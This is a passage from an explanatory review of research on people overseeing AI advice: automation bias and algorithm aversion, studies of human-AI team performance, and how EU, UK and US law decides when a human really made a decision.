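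Stakes also affect whether people want a system to act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 online participants three AI advisers and asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants chose none in 12% of cases when the adviser would give advice, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people can value a system's advice and still refuse to let it decide.

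### Agreement with one's own view

The simplest predictor of whether people accept an output is whether it matches what they already think. In the invented example, Marta and the model agreed in 64 cases before she saw its output, and were right in 54 of them (84%). In the 36 cases where they disagreed, the model was right in only 21 (58%). She therefore has good reason to trust an output more when it confirms her view.

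A model's agreement with a person is poor evidence that she is right when both make the same mistakes. A model that learned from a loan officer's past decisions will tend to agree with her, including where she was prejudiced, and her confidence will rise without good reason. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reviews earlier research showing that people rely on AI selectively, depending on whether it supports their existing beliefs. One study it cites, by Selten and colleagues (2023), found this among public officials who deal directly with citizens.

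People do not always want an adviser to agree with them, though. Park and colleagues measured each participant's values, then presented eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They built three advisers for each person from these measurements. One shared the person's reasons but recommended the opposite choice, another recommended the choice the person's values favoured but for different reasons, and the third agreed with the person on both the reasons and the choice.

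Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but disagreed with their choice. They picked it 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. When they imagined delegating a task to the advisers, their preferences shifted towards the one that agreed with both their reasons and their choice. People may want a new angle from a like-minded source when they seek advice, but want a task done their way when they delegate it.

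### Accountability and employers' norms

The largest experiment on professionals in this field comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who, in an earlier stage, had added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had behaved in that stage.

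About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

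The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one, which was very little. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

People can ignore most of a model's advice and still absorb some of its bias. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not remove the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences counted about equally in all three groups. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues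 (2025) in which biased recommendations from a language model also changed the decisions of people reviewing CVs.

Gaudeul and colleagues read the low uptake as algorithm aversion, but it might equally be the ordinary habit of discounting advice. A review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. The Joint Research Centre's study had no group with a human adviser, so it could not show whether the professionals minded that the advice came from a machine.

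The study's best-known finding about employers rests on much less evidence, interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they seldom learned whether their decisions had been correct. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that professionals often prioritised company interests but does not mention how few people were interviewed. The experiment did not include an employer, so it could not test this finding.

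Still, the finding fits the Polish job centres, where fear of superiors may have been one reason clerks almost never changed a category. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation. Accountability can therefore give employees a reason to check the model if they must answer for wrong decisions, or to agree with it if they must answer for every departure from it.

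### How both biases can be true

The same person can show both automation bias, which is following wrong outputs, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting right ones. Marta follows 15 wrong outputs and rejects 9 right ones. Owen follows 20 wrong outputs and rejects 3 right ones, so he looks more prone to automation bias and less prone to aversion, although the two are equally good at judging advice. Pushing people to accept more outputs, or fewer, reduces one error but increases the other. Both errors fall only when people get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, an ability measured by d′.

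Which error dominates seems to depend a good deal on whether people form their own view before seeing the model's output. In the fake video and rearrest experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, participants answered before seeing the model's output, and most kept their answer when they could revise it. In the film experiments, participants often had no answer until the AI supplied one. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions saw them along with the mammogram, before settling on a rating. This explanation is an inference from comparing different experiments, but it fits the results better than a general attitude to machines would.

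Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded participants' first answers before showing them the advice. Many workplaces instead put the model's score at the top of the file. If order matters as much as it seems to, the usual experiment will understate automation bias in those workplaces.

The participants are another reason for caution, since 20 of those 22 experiments used novices. The main experiments here are similar:

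| Experiments | Participants | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | 2,367 young adults and online workers | Forecasts in a laboratory or online |
| Logg and colleagues | Laypeople and professional forecasters | Estimates and forecasts |
| Berger and colleagues | 1,229 people, of whom about 150 were doctors | Ten earlier experiments |
| Cohen and colleagues, on confidence | 27 people | Visual puzzles |
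| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 online participants | Film questions |
| Park and colleagues | 121 online participants | Hypothetical dilemmas |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 bank and HR staff | Simulated hiring and lending |

None of these experiments studied professionals doing their own jobs. The doctors and bank staff worked on cases that the researchers had prepared. The findings on confidence, payment and seeing the system make errors come almost entirely from people who had less than an hour's experience with the system and no employer to answer to.

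Most evidence from real workplaces comes from the bail, sentencing and child protection studies, in which some officials rejected sound recommendations and others used a recommendation as cover. These studies show what professionals do over months and years, but they can seldom isolate why, because the model errors officials have seen, their workload and their fear of blame are all present at once.

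## Does adding a person make decisions better?

An organisation that can use a person, a model or both needs to know which arrangement gets the most decisions right. In the invented example, Marta would have got 69 of her 100 cases right alone, the model got 75, and Marta with the model got 76. The model improved her result by seven cases, but she improved on the model by only one. Researchers call the result augmentation when the combination beats the person alone, and synergy when it also beats the model alone.

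### Pooling 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

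The analysis reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two arrangements divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual results). This puts accuracy, errors and quality on one scale. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from a combination would beat one from people alone about 67% of the time, and one from the better performer about 44% of the time.

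The second comparison is demanding because it assumes the organisation already knows whether its staff or its model is better. An organisation that doesn't know might still benefit from combining them.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
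| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, which is too few to establish a gain, but the difference between creating and deciding is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document takes both insight and routine filling-in, so a person and an AI can each do the part that suits them. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and their results were inconclusive.

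Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, although the pooled data cannot prove this.

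### Generative AI

Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system the same researchers have since built to repeat the analysis for generative AI. AI agents search for new papers, extract the results and update the estimates on a schedule. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 comparisons, less than a tenth of the data, included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on those. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall is 0.20. Division of labour was associated with better results this time, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this finding as a hypothesis.

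The agents can misread papers. A checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The researchers' own checks were small. Still, the automated analysis and the earlier manual one reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

Results vary more between single experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people and AI did better together than either did alone in a question-answering contest. Teams of people and AI got 81.7% of the answers right, while people alone got slightly more than a third. Choosing the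 best AI on the team for each question would have gotten about three quarters right.

Some studies test only whether AI helps people make better decisions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate and cut their time on most requirements by 24% to 34%. This supports giving reviewers the assistant, but it does not show whether reviewers using the assistant are more accurate than the assistant alone.

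### Why two answers can beat one

Suppose a reviewer and a model each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 cases, both are wrong in 4, and they disagree in the other 32, where exactly one of them is right. Settling the disagreements by tossing a coin gives 64 + 16 = 80 correct decisions, no better than either alone. Someone who picks the right answer in three quarters of the disagreements reaches 64 + 24 = 88.

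Now suppose the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. They are both right in 72 cases, both wrong in 12, and disagree in only 16. With the same skill at picking the right answer when they disagree, the number of correct decisions is now 72 + 12 = 84.

The less accurate a reviewer is than the model, the better they must be at settling disagreements to improve on it. If the model gets 90 of 100 cases right, the reviewer gets 80 right and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 cases. The model is right in 18 of those, so the reviewer must settle more than 18 of the 26 correctly (69%) to beat it. This may be why human-AI combinations did badly when the AI was stronger.

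Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, work out when a rule that combines two answers and the confidence behind each can beat the better of the two sources alone. No such rule can do so once the sources' errors are too closely correlated. The predictions closely tracked the accuracy of real combinations on an image-labelling task with 145 people and 20 models. The simple formula for the limit on correlation holds only when both sources are barely better than guessing, so it is little help to an organisation with competent reviewers. The theory also leaves out discussions in which a person and a model reach an answer that neither had at first.

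In a recent study, doctors had almost no model errors to correct. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, was right on 36 of 40 cases. Before the doctors saw its answers, there were 23 cases that most senior physicians got right and 16 that most intermediate physicians got right. The model was right on all of these cases. With its help, the doctors improved to 33 and 27, still below the model's 36.

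People can also add information that the model lacks, as the child protection workers did when they looked up a family's records. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can only weigh them differently.

### Letting people adjust the output

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that were nearly identical and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

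The 108 participants who had to submit their chosen recommendation unchanged picked the algorithm 66% of the time. The 184 who could adjust it first picked the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. They were more confident in their predictions but slightly less accurate, missing by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the first group.

The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they changed those with larger errors less often and by less. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. Nobody told them the true results along the way, so they had no chance to learn from them.

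Letting people adjust a model's output makes them more willing to use it but makes the result less accurate. Whether adjustment is worth allowing depends on what people would use instead. Suppose an organisation saw the same figures, and staff who rejected the algorithm used a method that missed by *e* percentiles on average. The average miss would be 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × *e* without adjustment and 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × *e* with it. Allowing adjustment would reduce the average miss only if *e* were more than about 23.7, which is much worse than the algorithm's 17.4.

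The adjustments reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentiles, and experts with information of their own might have improved the predictions. Limiting the size of adjustments might reduce the loss without making people reject the algorithm, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will accept one they can change only slightly. But a limit would also stop a good reviewer from correcting a large error.

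### Explanations and written reasons

A common proposal is for the model to explain itself, so that people can see when its reasoning is wrong. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), where 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for ideas in global health. The study compared screening without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations, and with recommendations plus written reasons. The AI was GPT-4, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025).

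Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than evaluators without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons to the recommendations made evaluators more compliant but did not improve their decisions. The earlier version reports that the reasons mattered most on subjective criteria, where they led evaluators to follow the AI 12 percentage points more often. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

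*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the newest version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators who read the reasons rejected more ideas that an expert panel would have kept. The conference version had found that both kinds of AI help were better than none. Both versions use the panel's opinion as the standard of correctness, and nobody yet knows which ideas would have succeeded.

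Explanations may help more when people can find out whether the advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 below the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although that estimate comes from 24 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

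### Splitting the advice into parts

Another idea is to show people the separate assessments behind a model's overall answer, so that they can be more careful when these conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Participants judged whether the asking price in each of 16 German listings was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications together, and some participants also saw its separate verdicts on each. The researchers chose listings so that the overall advice was right exactly 75% of the time, both when the two verdicts agreed and when they conflicted.

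| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these, with an explanation for each verdict | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw more detail followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, they made more correct decisions. They were hardly better at telling good advice from bad (d′ was 0.31 in the first group and 0.38 in the last). All four groups would have done better by following the advice every time.

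When the separate verdicts matched, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

The experiment was designed so that conflicts between verdicts did not predict errors. In a system where they do, people might learn to use them, especially with feedback, which these participants did not get. The gain of about 3 percentage points from explanations alone was statistically significant, but the gain of about 2 points from separate verdicts was not. Neither improved people's ability to catch errors.

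### Judging before seeing the output

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing an AI's. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the others judged it afterwards.

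In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. In the first two cases, where the assessments were correct, 35% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63% of those who had seen the assessments. Judging first means judging without AI, so it avoids the harm of bad advice but misses the help of good advice.

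Most of the protection disappeared when those who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of people who saw the assessment before making any judgement, a difference that chance could explain. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, again found that people who judged first were less misled in their own judgement. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI's assessment pointed to guilt, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the assessment.

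These results suggest that an organisation should record the first judgement and act on it, for example by sending disagreements to a second person. Letting the same person revise that judgement alone could lose much of the benefit of asking for it.

Requiring a first judgement can also force people to reflect. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had to answer before seeing its suggestion were more accurate and less likely to follow it than those who saw it first, but they still followed some wrong suggestions. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods reduce over-reliance but take more effort. Busy staff may enter a careless first answer just to see the model's.

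### A model that sometimes gives no advice

Advice takes effort to consider even when it is good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. An AI advised some participants on every decision. For others, it declined to advise on randomly chosen decisions, so the quality of the advice was the same in both groups.

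When the AI sometimes gave no advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received, while others tended to accept less. The self-rated experts who got advice every time grew less willing to take it as the session went on, although it was always sound. The experiment suggests that repeatedly weighing advice against their own opinion tired them, and that breaks from advice gave them some relief.

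Exploratory results suggest that the self-rated experts also made more accurate decisions with the AI that withheld some of its advice. But the advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help, and the experiment could not test whether people became better at spotting errors. In practice, a model would withhold advice when it is unsure, which might lead people to trust it too much when it does answer.

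### Losing the skill to supervise

In all these experiments, people used whatever skill they already had. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation wears this skill away. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where machines ran the process and operators stepped in when something went wrong.

She argues that designers leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill and a current understanding of the process, which people get by doing the work that the machine now does. The first operators can rely on what they learned before automation, but their successors never learned it. People also monitor poorly, because they cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. A more reliable system therefore gives its operators less practice, so they need more training for the rare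 failure.

Some recent evidence fits this. After the Polish endoscopists had become used to their software, they found fewer adenomas without it than they had before, though that study was not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a better AI examined CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. This experiment supports the point about alertness but not the one about lost skill. The Allegheny call workers who corrected faulty scores had learned the job without scores, as Bainbridge's first operators had learned theirs without automation.

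The pay needed to keep people checking also rises sharply as a model's errors become rarer, according to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Even if pay stays the same, checks become harder to justify under the insurer's rule for luggage claims as the model improves. If the model is wrong once in 20 times, a £2 check that catches every error is worth paying for only if an error costs more than £40. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 times, an error must cost more than £2,000 for the same check to be worthwhile.

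People can also learn from working with a model. Berger and colleagues found three studies with results for each case, in which participants came to follow a better-performing AI more over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from. But this is skill at using a model, whereas a person who takes over when the model is unavailable needs skill at the task itself. Loss of skill matters less where nobody will ever take over, or where the model is so much better than its reviewers that their decisions would not be a useful fallback.

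The meta-analyses cannot settle Bainbridge's argument, because a single session of 30 cases is too short for anyone to lose a skill. A proper test would randomly assign professionals to work with or without a model for months, then measure how well both groups perform without it.

Without waiting for the evidence, an organisation could have staff do a share of their cases unaided. This would keep them in practice and show how well they do alone, which the organisation needs to know to judge whether they add anything. But it could harm the people in those cases. Doctors who switched off their colonoscopy software for every tenth patient would miss adenomas that it would have helped them find. Practising on recorded cases would avoid this harm, but it would only help if the skill carries over to live procedures.

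## What does the law count as a human decision, and who answers for it?

Many of the experiments with AI advice showed that a person can take part in a decision without improving it, but their involvement can still matter a great deal legally. In the EU, someone turned down for a job or a loan has different rights depending on whether a human made the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much involvement is enough for a decision to count as human.

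### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

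There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

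Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. As Chiodo and colleagues read the law, a refusal still falls under Article 22 if the officer is only a trivial monitor, who can stop the process but not change its result. On the current understanding, Article 22 no longer applies if a person makes one real choice at the end.

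### The SCHUFA ruling

The main case on Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

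In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effects were significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score and almost always refused applicants whose score was too low. The court therefore held that the score was itself an automated decision.

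The judges also considered the case where only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ a detailed explanation, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not give her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if no one complains. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law provides a valid exception. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

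The ruling is narrow. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. They did not examine any lending files, quantify "strongly", or settle whether a refusal signed by a loan officer is itself automated. The legal status of SCHUFA's calculation therefore depends on what the staff of other companies do with it. A lender's officers may judge independently and still refuse nearly every low scorer because the score is very accurate. To show that its officers really decide, a lender therefore needs records of how they reached their decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

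Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. A lender could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The present text still applies, and talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

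### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's revised rule, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. Therefore, if a score largely determines the outcome, that counts against a claim that a person made the decision.

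The AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is older than the Act but takes a similar approach. Reviewers should check a system's recommendations instead of routinely applying them, be able to go against them, and weigh factors the system left out.

Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

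### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, law enforcement and scoring people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisations that use these systems, called deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

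None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each case, so a human on the loop can be enough. A system can therefore comply with Article 14 and breach Article 22. Suppose a hiring tool has a trained overseer, a clear display and a stop button, but sends rejections by itself. It may satisfy Article 14, but every rejection is solely automated under Article 22 and needs one of the three exceptions.

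### American rules

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, and the most detailed test comes from California. Under privacy regulations that the state finalised in 2025, a business uses automated decision-making technology if software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. To stay outside the definition, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

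From January 2027, businesses that fall within the definition and make significant decisions, for example about jobs, housing or health care, must give notice before using the technology, explain it on request, and let people opt out. In many cases they need not offer an opt-out if they provide an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

State laws on health insurers take a simpler approach by reserving one kind of decision for a qualified person. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as not medically necessary. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires a medical director to review such denials personally and use independent medical judgment.

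These laws do not stop software from approving care. Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense where a wrong denial does far more harm than a wrong approval, but the laws protect patients only if the physician actually reviews the file.

### One reviewer with 30 seconds a case

These rules and the guidance on them differ in wording and consequences, but five conditions recur, some only by implication. The conditions are easiest to compare using an invented case in which an employer's software scores job applications and drafts rejections, and a reviewer has 30 seconds to confirm or change each one.

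| Condition | Where it comes from | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the output | EU and UK guidance, the AI Act, California | Has it on paper |
| Competence | EU guidance, the AI Act, California | Has it if she knows the job and the software |
| Information | EU and UK guidance, California | Can open the application but cannot read it |
| Time | Mainly the EDPS, otherwise implied | Does not have it |
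| A record of departures | Implied by the GDPR duty to show compliance and the AI Act's rules on keeping logs | Depends on the employer |

Thirty seconds is sometimes enough for a review. The EDPS gives the example of a photograph of a driver, where confirming that it shows a person driving takes a moment but judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. If the software rejects an applicant for lacking a compulsory driving licence, the reviewer can check this in 30 seconds. But if it rejects someone for a low "fit" score, she cannot read the application, look for what the score missed and form a view in that time.

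In a seven-hour day she handles 840 applications. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, she has time to read only 42 properly. If she reads 20 properly, she has about 16 seconds for each of the others.

Record-keeping can discourage reviewers from changing a system's decisions. Suppose confirming a rejection takes one click, but changing it requires a written reason that takes three minutes. Each change then takes as long as six other cases, so a reviewer with a daily target will make few of them. An employer could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons on a random sample of confirmed rejections, and by allowing time to write both kinds.

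On these facts, the rejections that depend on a score would probably count as solely automated in the EU and the UK, and as automated decision-making in California. No court has set a minimum review time, so a case in which reviewers spent three or four minutes on each file would be harder to classify.

The employer could keep using the software if it accepted that the software makes the decisions, told applicants so, and had the same reviewer handle only the cases that people contest. If 3% of the 840 applicants contested their decisions, she would have about 17 minutes for each. In the EU, the employer would still need an exception, most likely the one for contracts. Applicants would have to know that they can object, and those who did not object would get no review. But the reviewer could spend her time on cases she can review properly, and the employer would be more honest about how the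 decisions were made.

### The charge that review is a formality

Wagner (2019) uses "quasi-automation" for cases where a person formally decides but the system's recommendation shapes the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which cites Wagner, argues that a process is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. *Illusion of Control* (Kaczmarczyk, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about EU law, finding that human review in many applications amounts to passive authorisation, with no real capacity to question or change the algorithm's decision.

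The EDPS's strongest example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and could override the software, but many processed them without proper review because policies and targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

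Authority, competence and information were not enough there, because the employer wanted something else from its staff. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS therefore adds the condition that the overseer's intentions must fit the role, which the statutes mostly leave out. The bank and personnel staff the Joint Research Centre interviewed had similar priorities. The EDPS reports that some job centre managers in Poland discouraged or even prohibited clerks from changing a category.

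Another objection is that formal review can make a poor system look acceptable. An organisation may test its software less thoroughly if it expects staff to catch the errors. According to the EDPS, this happened with Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment adviser. The providers assumed that oncologists would notice unsuitable recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

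Defenders of review can reply that it is worth having even if it is inaccurate. If somebody must sign the decision, the applicant has somebody to question, and at least one employee has a duty to look at the case. A reviewer who catches only one wrongful rejection in ten still helps that one applicant. An applicant who contests a refusal also brings new facts, such as that her date of birth was recorded wrongly or that she has already paid a debt, so the second look is much better informed than the first.

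This is a good argument for review after a complaint, but a weaker one for signing off every case beforehand. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so if a court accepts a 30-second check as human involvement, the employer escapes the prohibition and the applicant loses her rights under Article 22 to human intervention and to contest the decision. A careless reviewer can therefore leave her with less protection than no reviewer would. The SCHUFA judges worried about a similar gap when they refused to treat the score as only a preparatory step.

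The EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system decides and add effective oversight on that basis. This is advice rather than a rule, because the paper does not offer a legal interpretation. Following it would remove much of the incentive to employ people only to sign off on a system's decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

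A signature also shows whom to blame. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the technology, or the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Uber required the employee at the wheel to keep her hands above it and her foot above the brake without touching either, because touching them would switch off the self-driving mode. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes before the crash. Uber had not programmed the software to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crossing. The employee had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone, but investigators also found that the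 company had a poor safety culture.

Prosecutors charged the employee and not the company. She was plainly at fault, but the idea of a crumple zone still applies. The objection is that hers was only one of several failures, and the people responsible for the others had months to prevent them.

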